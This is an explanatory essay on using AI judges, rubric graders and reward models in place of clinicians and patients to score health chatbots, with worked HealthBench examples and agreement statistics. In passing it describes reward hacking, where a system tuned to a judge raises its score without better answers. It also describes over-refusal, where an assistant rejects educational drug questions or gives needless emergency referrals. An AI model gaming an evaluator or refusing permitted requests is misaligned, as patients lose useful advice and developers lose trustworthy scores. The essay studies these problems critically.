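# Model-Based Judges and Human Values in Public Health AI

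## What synthetic evaluators are and how health chatbots are tuned to them

A health chatbot is a program that answers people's questions about symptoms, medicines, vaccines and care in conversation. Most current ones run on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Before a government, hospital or company offers a chatbot to the public, and each time it changes the software, someone should check whether the answers are good. Experts can do this, but *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes expert annotation as slow and expensive. Developers increasingly give the work to a second AI model. A synthetic evaluator is any AI model that does this work in place of people, by scoring another system's output, comparing two outputs, or reacting to them as a user might.

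Developers publish the scores and also tune their systems to raise them. This is a problem when a higher score doesn't go with an answer that serves people better. People disagree about how often that happens, especially for trust, emotional tone and cultural fit, and about whose opinion should settle the question. Cultural fit is how well advice suits the recipient's language, norms, family setting, health system and means.

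On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". The physician Céline Gounder, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), asked it 37 questions on subjects including autism and vaccines, and reported that it got some right and some wrong. Official sources will not reassure everyone, either. In a survey of 2,205 US adults cited in TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, about half trusted the advice of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, down from 75% in 2022. The same article describes a University of Pennsylvania trial of a chatbot that talked with parents about the HPV vaccine. A few minutes with the chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate about as much as standard written materials did, but 45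 days later more of the parents who had read the written materials still intended to go ahead. An evaluator that scored only the conversations could not have detected this later difference.

### Four kinds of evaluator

The most common kind of synthetic evaluator is the model judge, a language model that receives another system's answer and instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict. It may score a single answer or choose the better of two. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 studies and found single-answer scoring in 42 of them and pairwise comparison in seven. In 27 of the studies, more than half, OpenAI's GPT models were the only judges. Judges are known to favor the answer that comes first, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models (Li, Li and colleagues).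 Some developers therefore combine several models into a judge panel, or jury, and take a vote or an average.

A rubric grader is a model judge with a much narrower task. Someone, usually a physician, writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular conversation. The grader only marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is calculated from the marks and weights. This score is easier to inspect than a bare "7 out of 10" because a reader can dispute any single mark.

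A reward model has to be trained, whereas a judge needs only a prompt. Developers collect pairs of answers in which someone has marked the one they preferred, and adjust the model until it scores the preferred answer higher. The trained model then gives any new answer a single score, without reasons. The boundary between trained and prompted evaluators is not always sharp. In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark (a standard set of test cases), Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a prompted GPT-5.1 as their main rubric grader, alongside a small model they trained on about 52,000 decisions by physicians about whether an answer met a rubric criterion.

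Unlike the other evaluators, which give the chatbot a mark, simulated users react to it. A developer tells a language model to play a worried mother or a man with diabetes who has little money, lets it talk with the chatbot, and then looks at what the simulated user asks, whether it calms down, and what it says it would do next. The same method can simulate a whole audience. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, mention work that simulates human behaviour with AI agents to inform public health policy.

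### Measuring, selecting, training

All of these evaluators yield a proxy score, a number that stands in for what one cares about. A developer can use the score only for measurement, running the finished system through the evaluator and reporting the result without changing the system. In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 37 of the 49 studies used judges in this way.

Selection goes a step further. The developer makes several versions of a prompt, a response or a whole system, scores them all and keeps the best. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe this process unusually openly in *MDIA*. They work for TietAI, which sells the platform under test, and they used a model grader's scores to compare a long series of versions of their clinical assistant. One component checked each drug against the patient's condition before the system wrote anything. When the developers ran that check on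 every kind of task, the score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50 cases, because the assistant had begun to refuse educational requests that merely mentioned a drug. They then limited the check to prescriptions, discharge handouts and similar documents. The change was probably sensible, but how cautious the system should be is a question about patients, and the developers were guided by a model's scores on 50 cases.

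Training uses the evaluator's score to adjust the system's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, over many rounds. Selection and training are both forms of optimisation, meaning any choice of prompts, responses or weights that raises the proxy score. Unlike measurement alone, optimisation carries a risk of reward hacking, in which the score rises without any improvement in the value it is meant to represent.

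Training with AI feedback grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic used a language model to make some of those comparisons, in a method it called Constitutional AI. The general method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A later technique, direct preference optimisation, achieves a similar result without a separate reward model.

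This remains rare in published health research. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that judges supplied the training signal in three of 49 studies. In nine more, a judge was part of a larger system of AI agents and fed its assessments back to them. None of the training pipelines had got beyond a prototype. But a literature review covers only published work, so it would miss most of what commercial developers do in-house.

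### How a rubric grader arrives at a score

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message that the tested system must answer. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and the material covers 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Covering a language does not guarantee that the criteria suit the people who speak it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 unique criteria. It also says that some of the conversations came from human testers who tried to make the models fail and others were generated synthetically, which means that a model wrote the part of the patient in some of them.

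*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. It comes from another vendor, which used HealthBench to test its own assistant. Physicians first write the criteria for a conversation and give each a weight between −10 and +10. Positive weights reward correct or helpful content, and negative weights penalize misinformation and harmful suggestions. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The conversations fall under seven themes, such as emergency referrals, global health and responding under uncertainty. No axis or theme is devoted to emotional tone or trust, though a physician can still write an individual criterion about kindness. The closest axis, communication quality, covers whether the text is clear, well structured and at the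 right technical level.

The tested system then writes its answer, and a grader model decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. At launch the grader was GPT-4.1, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI. Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The score is

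$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Only the positive weights count in the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores exactly 1. In one case from Ravichandran and colleagues, a patient with haemophilia keeps bleeding while his blood pressure falls. The assistant gained 7 points for mentioning fluids. It did not tell the user to call for emergency help, so it lost 10 points under a negative criterion and missed the 10 available for giving that advice in the opening sentences. It also missed 8 points by not giving a specific dose. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

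The effect of that minus sign depends on the implementation. Ravichandran and colleagues cut off each answer's score at 0 and 1, so this answer counts as zero, the same as a useless but harmless one. For HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark in the same family, *InclusionMed* (2026) cuts off only the average over all cases, so a dangerous answer can lower the overall score. That rule seems better if the concern is harm.

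### An invented example

In a made-up case, a parent writes: "My daughter is due for her measles vaccine next week. My sister swears it gave her son autism. I can't sleep. Is it safe?" A physician has written four criteria, and two chatbots answer.

Answer A reads like a good leaflet. It explains that large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism, that a mild fever or rash may follow within two weeks, and that the parent should keep the appointment. Answer B begins with the parent's sleepless nights and acknowledges that her sister's story is hard to set aside. It gives the same finding about autism, omits the side effects, and ends by saying it is fine to put the vaccine off until she feels ready.

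| Invented criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that studies found no link with autism | +8 | met | met |
| Names common side effects and their timing | +5 | met | not met |
| Acknowledges the parent's fear before advising | +3 | not met | met |
| Tells the parent that postponing is fine | −6 | not met | met |
| Score | | 13/16 = 0.81 | 5/16 = 0.31 |

Answer A scores much higher, though a worried parent might well like it less. The physician has good reason for the −6, since a postponed dose can become a missed one and the child can catch measles in the meantime. But a parent who feels brushed off may also stay away, and no score in the table would reflect that.

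The weights largely determine which answer scores higher. Suppose somebody who cared more about the parent's state of mind set the acknowledgement at +10 and the penalty for postponing at −2. The possible total becomes 23, Answer A gets 13/23 or 0.57, and Answer B gets 16/23 or 0.70, so the order reverses even though neither answer has changed. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. It proposes generating rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. That would make the weights easier to trace, but guidelines cover side effects better than a parent's distress.

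### HealthBench's successors

HealthBench is already becoming less useful for comparing the strongest systems. The InclusionMed Collaboration collected 388 candidate health benchmarks, re-ran eight of them on the same eight models, and dropped HealthBench because its scores no longer separated the models well enough. The collaboration kept HealthBench Professional and scored 22 recent models on it.

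HealthBench Professional consists of 525 cases that OpenAI drew from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a model. About a third came from physicians who were looking for weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product scored 59.0, while answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The article also points out that OpenAI built the test and scored its own models on it.

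Something similar turned up in China. Zheng and colleagues assembled 2,500 cases, 1,004 of them written for lay people, and gave each exactly 30 unweighted yes-or-no criteria. When they had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians mark the answers, the average answer met 10.19 criteria of the 30. I doubt that so many hospital doctors give poor advice

Rubric scores measure how much an answer covers, but a doctor may leave things out on purpose because a patient can take in only so much. A model that outscores physicians on such a test has covered more of the rubric's items, which may not be what the reader needed.

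Scores also depend on the scoring rule and the grader. Zheng and colleagues' eleven models scored 39.6–52.1, but only 17.8–32.9 under a stricter rule that gives no credit until an answer meets ten criteria. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's assistant scored 0.627 on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap nearly as large as its claimed lead over OpenAI's product. The assistant runs on Gemini models, so grader bias toward related models could explain the gap, but one comparison cannot show that.

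### Measuring agreement between a judge and people

Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which both give the same verdict, but it can be very misleading when one verdict is rare. Suppose a clinician and a model judge each read the same 100 chatbot answers and flag the harmful ones. Each flags four, with only one in common. They agree on that answer and on the 93 that neither flagged, so raw agreement is 94%, even though the judge missed three of the four answers the clinician thought harmful.

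Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Both raters call 96% of answers safe, so by chance they would agree on "safe" in 0.96 × 0.96 of cases and on "harmful" in 0.04 × 0.04, a total of 0.923. Their observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.22, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that passed all 100 answers would raise raw agreement to 96% but have a kappa of 0. If each rater had flagged half the answers, 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

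*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that shows this pattern in real data. Three experts labelled each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions. At least two of the three agreed on 95.8% of the answers, yet a chance-corrected measure related to kappa was modest because severe problems were rare. The 95.8% is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the scales had only two or three levels, and on a two-level scale at least two of three raters must agree.

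Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. If patients score five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of ten and a judge scores them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1 although the two never give the same score. That is good enough for ranking chatbots but useless for applying a pass mark of 7, because the judge would release three of the answers and the patients none.

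### Whose judgement serves as the reference

Each of these statistics measures agreement with a group of people, called the reference group. In health, the main candidates are clinicians, patients and their families, community health workers, public health professionals, and the wider public.

Raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake. A clinician notices a missing drug interaction that a patient could not spot. The patient knows whether the answer was frightening, and a community health worker may know that the clinic it recommends is a day's travel away. Public health professionals have to consider other children as well as the one in the question. Ratings also depend on what researchers ask. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 US physicians compared answers without knowing which system had written them, and rated them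 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality and verifiability, among other things. Those are sensible priorities for a doctor at work, but the parent in the invented example would be unlikely to start with source quality.

To capture both professional and public views, Zhou and colleagues recruited ten professionals, including nurses, social workers and community health workers, and ten members of the public who had looked for information on vaccines, opioid use disorder or partner violence. The public participants for the last two topics had experienced the problem themselves. Someone with a violent partner may care first about whether the partner could find the conversation, which a rating of medical accuracy doesn't measure.

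Members of any one group also disagree with one another. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report agreement on HealthBench as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a rater overlooks criteria that an answer meets and when the rater ticks criteria that it fails. Scores ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between the model grader and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between one physician and another. The grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. These figures do not measure how well it agrees with patients.

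The gap persists in the newest work. On HealthBench Professional, the ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* all scored higher on patient communication (median 69.1) than on clinical decision-making (median 55.5). Physicians wrote the criteria for both scores, which apply to conversations between a clinician and a model. The InclusionMed Collaboration acknowledges that none of the five benchmarks in its index is primarily about helping patients and the public.

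## The case for letting model judges stand in for people

People who favour model judges start with the practical limits of human review. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at the Mayo Clinic in which physicians checked an AI assistant's answers to surgical patients' questions. Over five months, 112 patients produced 1,285 exchanges. Two physicians read each one, so the study needed 2,570 readings, not counting any discussion of disagreements. The physicians found fault with 357 of the answers, or 28%. A hospital that cannot spare physicians for such a review may well run its assistant anyway, leaving similar faults undetected.

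Researchers are short of reviewers too. Of the 49 studies in the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 13 used no human experts to check the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. A model judge can read everything, usually at low cost. However, Li, Li and colleagues mention a global health evaluation in which costs rose and performance fell when the work moved from English to Kinyarwanda.

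Human reviewers are also inconsistent. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a scoping review, cites studies in which raters interpreted the same criteria differently or had trouble distinguishing adjacent scores. Defenders of model judges argue that replacing one qualified physician with another also changes some verdicts, yet nobody considers the review worthless as a result. They conclude that a model judge should be an acceptable substitute for a physician if it disagrees with physicians no more often than physicians disagree with each other.

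### Matching people as well as people match each other

*PatientAgentBench*, by Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon (2026), is a recent test of that standard. It evaluates assistants that book appointments and request refills as well as answering questions. A simulated patient talks with the assistant for up to 15 turns. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then each score the conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including clinical safety and conversational quality. A 3 is a pass. Both models also receive the patient's full record, which matters because none of the 49 studies in the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues had tested whether judges take a patient's history into account. The team ran 12,000 conversations, which produced 144,000 scores.

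To check the jury, eight licensed clinicians gave about 500 scores across 75 of the conversations without seeing the models' scores. The jury came within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of conversations, depending on the dimension, while clinicians came within one point of each other in 63% to 93%. The jury did especially well on triage, or assessing how urgently someone needs care, where it reached 84%, compared with 70% between clinicians. On clinical helpfulness, the figures were 80% and 63%.

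Li, Akhtar and colleagues report that MedHELM, a suite of medical tasks whose developers recruited 49 clinicians, shows the same pattern as HealthBench. But *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which models agreed with experts clearly less often than the experts agreed with one another.

| Reference group | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
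|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, HealthBench | F1 | 0.572–0.706 | 0.569–0.730 |
| Clinicians, MedHELM | intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Clinicians, PatientAgentBench | within one point | 79–93% | 63–93% |
| Experts, Szymanski and colleagues | agreement | 60–64% | 72–75% |

The intraclass correlation in the second row measures how closely raters' scores match, where 1 is a perfect match. Both values are low. The judge reaches the human standard on MedHELM mainly because the clinicians' standard is so low, and a developer who needs a dependable score for a single answer would not get it from the judge or the clinicians.

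Two evaluators with the same rate of agreement can also do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each physician in a large pool overlooks one harmful answer in ten, but different physicians overlook different ones. Somebody will eventually notice each kind of mistake. A model that also overlooks one in ten might miss every harmful answer about one drug, in every conversation it reads. Li, Akhtar and colleagues worry most about what they call shared ignorance, in which the judge and the chatbot learned from similar text and lack the same knowledge. The judge then approves exactly the errors the chatbot tends to make, and their agreement looks like success. Physicians can still expose such errors, but only if they know about them and the errors appear in the sample they read.

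Judge panels help with this less than one might hope. If each of three judges is wrong on a share $p$ of the answers, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong with probability

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p$ at 15%, the panel is wrong about 6% of the time. But if the judges' mistakes correlate at 0.6, Li, Akhtar and colleagues estimate that the panel is wrong about 11% of the time, which removes most of the benefit. They took the 0.6 from a finding that two language models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, which is only a rough substitute for a correlation between judges of health answers. They recommend drawing panels from different model families.

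### The surgical assistant

The Mayo Clinic study is the better evidence in one respect, because its questions came from real patients. Two physicians sorted each exchange into one of four categories: a satisfactory answer, an unsatisfactory answer, or, for questions outside the assistant's remit such as those about cost, rightly declining or wrongly engaging. When the physicians disagreed, they discussed the case until they reached a consensus, with a third physician if necessary.

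Collaco and colleagues wrote the same decision steps into the judge's prompt. They refined the prompt on 132 questions that physicians had invented, then used it unchanged on the real exchanges. The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 1,196 of 1,285 cases, or 93.1%. A judge that called every exchange a satisfactory answer would have agreed with them 69% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also high, at 0.852.

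The figures are a good argument for using the judge as a filter. It marked 372 answers as incorrect. A physician who read only those would do 29% of the reading and still find 322 of the 357 faulty answers. Whether missing the other 35 is tolerable depends on how serious their errors are, since a wrong answer about when to stop a blood thinner could kill someone, while a vague one about when a bruise will fade is a nuisance.

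The judge also rejected 50 answers that the physicians had accepted. In half of these, the reason given was that the answer was incomplete or did not address the precise question. In ten more, the assistant had given a generic or overcautious instruction to seek emergency care, often without dealing with the patient's concern. Some patients would probably agree with the judge's verdicts here, and a defender can fairly say that disagreeing with the physicians is not always a mistake.

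Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, the judge rated 71.1% of the assistant's answers correct, close to the physicians' 72.2%. That is good enough for reporting the assistant's average performance, but the judge's rating of any single answer is less reliable. The judge and the assistant also both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge, and Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model may have contributed to the result. They do not claim to have shown that the judge is equivalent to a physician, which would have required setting an acceptable margin of error in advance.

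### Why narrow questions raise agreement

Results in the wider literature are encouraging on average but vary widely. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that judges often show moderate to strong alignment with experts. Raw agreement ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies (median 83%), kappa from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten (median 0.78), and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 (median 0.69). These are small subsets of the 134 studies in the review, and they may overstate how well judges typically do, since a team whose judge did badly has less reason to publish.

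Much of the variation in agreement between model judges and experts comes from the kind of question. A judge that checked 13,290 individual statements in hospital summaries against patients' records agreed with experts on 89% of them. Agreement was 73% for mental health counselling. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern, with agreement of 0.82–0.93 on structured documentation and 0.47–0.71 on complex reasoning.

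Google researchers have tried to turn broad questions for raters into narrow ones. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) replaced ratings on a scale with a longer list of yes-or-no questions. They tested this method on queries about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity. To take an invented example, instead of rating from 1 to 5 how well an answer uses the patient's test results, a rater might say whether it mentions the patient's blood sugar, whether it says that the value is high, and so on.

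A narrow question helps because it leaves the rater little to decide beyond whether the answer contains the information. A rater using a scale has to decide what counts as using the results well, weigh what the answer includes against what it leaves out, and then choose between a 3 and a 4. Two raters can notice the same things in an answer and still disagree at any of these steps. Stray mistakes also tend to cancel over a long list of narrow questions.

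Human raters take a long time to work through a long list of questions, so the Google team had a Gemini model remove those that did not apply to a given answer. The model classified relevance correctly only 77% of the time, measured against the majority view of three medical experts, but agreement between raters held up. The shortened list cut rating time by more than half, and it was both quicker than the scale and produced higher agreement.

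The team also tested whether worse answers got lower scores. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, they generated one set of answers using the person's full health data and another with key measurements missing and an instruction not to use personal data. An automated grader reliably scored the second set lower when it used yes-or-no questions, but the drop was smaller and inconsistent when it used a rating scale. The yes-or-no questions are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a change has made the answers worse, at least when the fault is missing data.

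But the disagreement remains even when the questions are narrow, because whoever wrote the rubric settled it beforehand on the graders' behalf. In the invented vaccine case earlier, two graders would easily agree that Answer B acknowledges the parent's fear. They might disagree strongly about whether that should earn 3 points or 10, but they don't get to decide that. Graders can therefore agree closely while using a rubric that many patients would reject.

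Models also have more trouble judging some qualities than others. In their study of 1,080 answers, cited earlier as an example of misleading raw agreement, Diekmann and colleagues compared labels from five openly available models, all now old, with those of medically trained annotators on eight criteria. The models matched the annotators 95% to 99% of the time on whether an answer fits the scientific consensus, and 13% to 89% of the time on missing content. They averaged 49% agreement on empathy.

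The high figures are somewhat suspect because bad answers were rare. Diekmann and colleagues therefore also tested the judges on scientific consensus with 35 false but plausible answers. The only one that fooled the judges linked Kyasanur Forest disease, a viral infection, to unpasteurised milk. So even these models did not simply approve every answer on questions of established fact.

### What agreement within one point conceals

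The headline figure from PatientAgentBench needs more careful interpretation because two raters can score within one point of each other by chance. On a five-point scale, raters choosing at random would do so 52% of the time, since 13 of the 25 possible pairs qualify. If they chose only among 3, 4 and 5, the figure would be 78%. Vatanparvar and colleagues chose conversations from across the scale, which makes chance agreement less likely, but a chance-corrected measure would be more informative.

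Scores one point apart also count as agreement by this measure, even when the clinicians pass the assistant and the jury fails it, as happens if they give a conversation 3 and 2 for safety. On average, the jury scored safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians did, workflow accuracy 0.67 points lower and triage 0.52 points lower. It was slightly more generous on task completion. Vatanparvar and colleagues regard the strictness as desirable, because a strict judge is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a problem. That is reasonable when a clinician checks the alarms, but an assistant tuned to satisfy the jury may give more warnings and referrals than clinicians think patients need.

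The comparison with human disagreement also favors the jury. Vatanparvar and colleagues measured the jury against the average of the clinicians' scores, but measured the clinicians against one another. If two clinicians give a conversation a 2 and a 4, they count as disagreeing because they are two points apart. Their average is 3, so a jury score of 2, 3 or 4 counts as agreement. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so most competent raters will agree more closely with the average than with a single colleague. A fairer test would leave out one clinician at a time and see whether the jury or that clinician comes closer to the average of the rest. Without that test, the jury's 84% agreement against the clinicians' 70% does not show that the jury is as good as another clinician at assessing triage.

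A judge's measured agreement with experts can depend a great deal on which reference is used. Li, Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

Two further decisions may have raised the PatientAgentBench figures. The team tried larger juries and kept the pair of models that agreed best with clinicians. It also studied the disagreements on the 75 conversations to refine the scoring criteria, so any agreement measured afterward would partly reflect the fit to those conversations.

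### From clinicians to patients

Nearly all of these comparisons use clinicians as the reference group. The Amazon study used eight clinicians, and a model played every patient. In the Mayo Clinic study, real patients supplied the questions, but three physicians did the judging. Metwally and McDuff used both experts and non-experts, but the non-experts applied a rubric rather than saying, as patients, what had helped them.

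Matching clinicians does show something about how well an assistant serves patients. If it fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction, the patient is badly served whatever they think of the answer, and a clinician is the right person to notice. For qualities on which clinicians and patients may differ, the inference is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose that a judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with clinicians' scores, and clinicians' scores correlate at 0.5 with patients'. Writing $J$, $C$ and $P$ for the three, the correlation between the judge and the patients must lie in the range

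$$r_{JC}\,r_{CP} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JC}^2)(1-r_{CP}^2)}$$

which here runs from −0.12 to 0.92. The judge might track patients closely or not at all, and the study with clinicians cannot tell a developer which.

The jury agreed with clinicians most often on conversational quality, at 93%. The criteria for that dimension penalise "presumptuous empathy". Vatanparvar and colleagues give "You're not alone" and "You've got this" as examples of formulaic language that can bury medical guidance, and they warn that presumptuous empathy can feel patronising and erode trust. That may well be true, but it is a claim about patients, and the 93% shows only that the jury and the clinicians applied the criteria alike.

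Defenders can answer that a judge doesn't have to be tested against clinicians. A developer who cares about patients' opinions can collect some and test the judge against those. The study by Szymanski and colleagues offers some support for this approach, because the models that agreed with experts 60–64% of the time agreed with laypeople 80% of the time. However, laypeople who rate answers for a study are not quite the same as patients with something at stake.

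### Correcting a consistent bias

Defenders of model judges have a good reply to the objection that the judges are too strict. If a bias is consistent, developers can measure it and correct for it. When a jury scores safety 0.95 points too low, they can add 0.95 to its average, and if they only want to rank assistants, they don't need the correction. Human reviewers have biases too, and a changing group of busy clinicians is probably harder to calibrate than one model with a fixed prompt.

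This works only if the bias is the same for every assistant and every kind of case. In PatientAgentBench, the two jury models were also among the ten contestants, and they came first and second, with overall scores of 4.25 and 4.22. They may simply be the best, since the team hid the models' names from the jury and the third-placed model scored almost as high, at 4.20. But if the jury favoured output from related models, adding the same 0.95 to every contestant's safety score would not remove that advantage. Checking for this would require a separate estimate of the bias for each contestant, and 75 conversations spread over ten models leaves seven or eight for each.

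Bias can also change with the material. Li, Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered them. Bias can change over time too, since companies update their models, sometimes without notice. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that none of their 49 studies checked whether a judge's performance stayed stable, and none used established techniques for calibrating or normalising scores.

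Statistical correction is therefore still mostly unproven in this field, though it is reasonable to expect it to work. It also requires human ratings, and it brings the judge closer only to the people who gave them. Adding 0.95 to the safety scores would make Amazon's jury agree better with clinicians, but a developer who wanted it to agree with patients would need to collect ratings from patients.

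## The case for letting the people served set the standard

Critics of clinician-based checks start from the people who receive the advice. Their argument has four premises:

1. Health advice does good only if people understand it, accept it and act on it.
2. The people who receive the advice are the best witnesses to whether they do.
3. Model judges differ from those people in a patterned way.
4. Tuning a chatbot to a judge's scores therefore moves it towards the judge's taste wherever the two differ.

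Supporters of this view conclude that patients, families and communities should set the standard for trust, tone and cultural fit, and that developers should rely on a model-based judge only as far as it reproduces those people's verdicts.

People can hardly benefit from health advice they don't understand or accept. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues surveyed 191 US caregivers about chatbot answers on children's infections. One described being overwhelmed by a long answer while looking after a sick child. Another feared that vague guidance could delay a trip to the emergency room. Even if those answers were accurate, they would have done little good. But understanding and acceptance aren't enough, because a parent can understand false advice and follow it.

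The claim that people are the best witnesses holds better for whether they accept an answer than for whether they understand it or will act on it. A parent knows best whether an answer made her feel brushed off. But she may wrongly think she understood it, so asking her to repeat the instructions is a better test than asking whether they were clear. It is even harder for her to predict what she will do. In the HPV vaccine trial mentioned earlier, the written materials' advantage over the chatbot appeared only 45 days later.

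People also don't reliably report their own criteria. Before the caregivers saw any answers, nearly half of them gave empathy low importance. When they later rated answers, they tended to be more satisfied with the ones they found warmer. Their reactions to answers are therefore better evidence of what they value than a list of their priorities.

The word "patterned" carries much of the argument. If a judge's mistakes were random, they would push a chatbot in no particular direction and would mostly cancel over many answers. Suppose instead that every extra paragraph makes an answer worse for users by an amount $c$, and that the judge agrees with users except that it adds a bonus $b$ for each paragraph. An extra paragraph then changes the judge's score by

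$$\Delta J = b - c$$

If $b$ is larger than $c$, the score rises with every added paragraph, so a developer who follows the score will keep making the answers worse for users. Even a small bias can have this effect if it is always in the same direction.

### A shared taste for model-written replies

One possible source of such a pattern is self-preference, a model judge's tendency to give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Models from different companies learn from much of the same material, so a judge might also favour a competitor's output.

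In a preprint, *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) tested this on 157 requests for medical advice that prostate cancer patients had sent to the Mayo Clinic. They collected the care team's reply to each request and had a GPT-4-based assistant with access to the patients' records write another. Three clinicians graded all 314 replies without knowing their source, and senior clinicians reviewed the cases where the grades differed widely. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also graded the replies, using the same rubric.

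The clinicians preferred the care team's replies for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the assistant's only for empathy. They were also more likely to say that the assistant's replies needed major editing or that they would not use those replies. The models scored the assistant's replies higher on all four criteria. GPT-4o's scores averaged 17.70 out of 20 for the assistant and 15.83 for the care team, a lead of 1.87 points. The assistant's lead was 1.91 points when Gemini scored the replies and 1.93 when Llama did.

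These margins are almost identical, although GPT-4o is the only one of the three from the company that made GPT-4. This fits a general preference for model-written prose better than a preference for a model's own style. GPT-4's ratings would be the most direct test of self-preference, but the preprint reports them inconsistently. According to the text, GPT-4 favoured the assistant, but the averages printed with a chart show it favouring the care team. Hao and colleagues suggest that models rate polished writing as better because they learn from well-formed text. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

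The clinicians weren't neutral either. They came from the clinic's own prostate cancer specialty and may have preferred replies that sounded like their colleagues'. Clinicians may also favor the treatments they would choose themselves, much as models may favor prose like their own. In an earlier round of grading, one clinician remarked that a drug the reply suggested wasn't necessarily incorrect, but that they would generally recommend another.

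The messages in this study contained private health information, and the team did not involve patients, so no patient rated anything. This is the study's largest gap for the present argument. The study shows that models and clinicians differed, but patients could have agreed with either. It gives some support to the idea that patients are better placed to judge, because the clinicians dropped trustworthiness, one of their original criteria, partly because they found it hard to judge from a patient's point of view. They replaced it with empathy, which they felt able to grade.

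### Criteria that professionals wrote

Model-based judges also apply the priorities of whoever writes their instructions, and in health that is usually a professional. Huang and colleagues argue that existing frameworks for evaluating medical chatbots come mainly from theory, earlier literature and experts, and that nobody had checked them against what satisfies users. They had each caregiver rate six GPT-4o answers on eight common criteria, then calculated how strongly the ratings on each criterion were associated with overall satisfaction.

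Usefulness mattered most for satisfaction. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53, which would raise a 50% chance to 72%. Comprehensiveness, or how many aspects an answer covered, had no detectable effect (a multiplier of 1.05). This casts some doubt on rubrics that award points for each item an answer covers. Caregivers complained most often about excessive length, in 120 of 415 negative comments.

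But caregivers also wanted enough explanation. Depth of explanation had the second-largest effect, at 2.15, and 116 comments complained of too little detail. Huang and colleagues found that those who complained were often missing a concrete next step, a source or a reason for the advice. A rubric could reward all of these if its writers included them. Professional authorship is therefore the easiest source of bias to remove, since a developer can ask caregivers to write criteria too.

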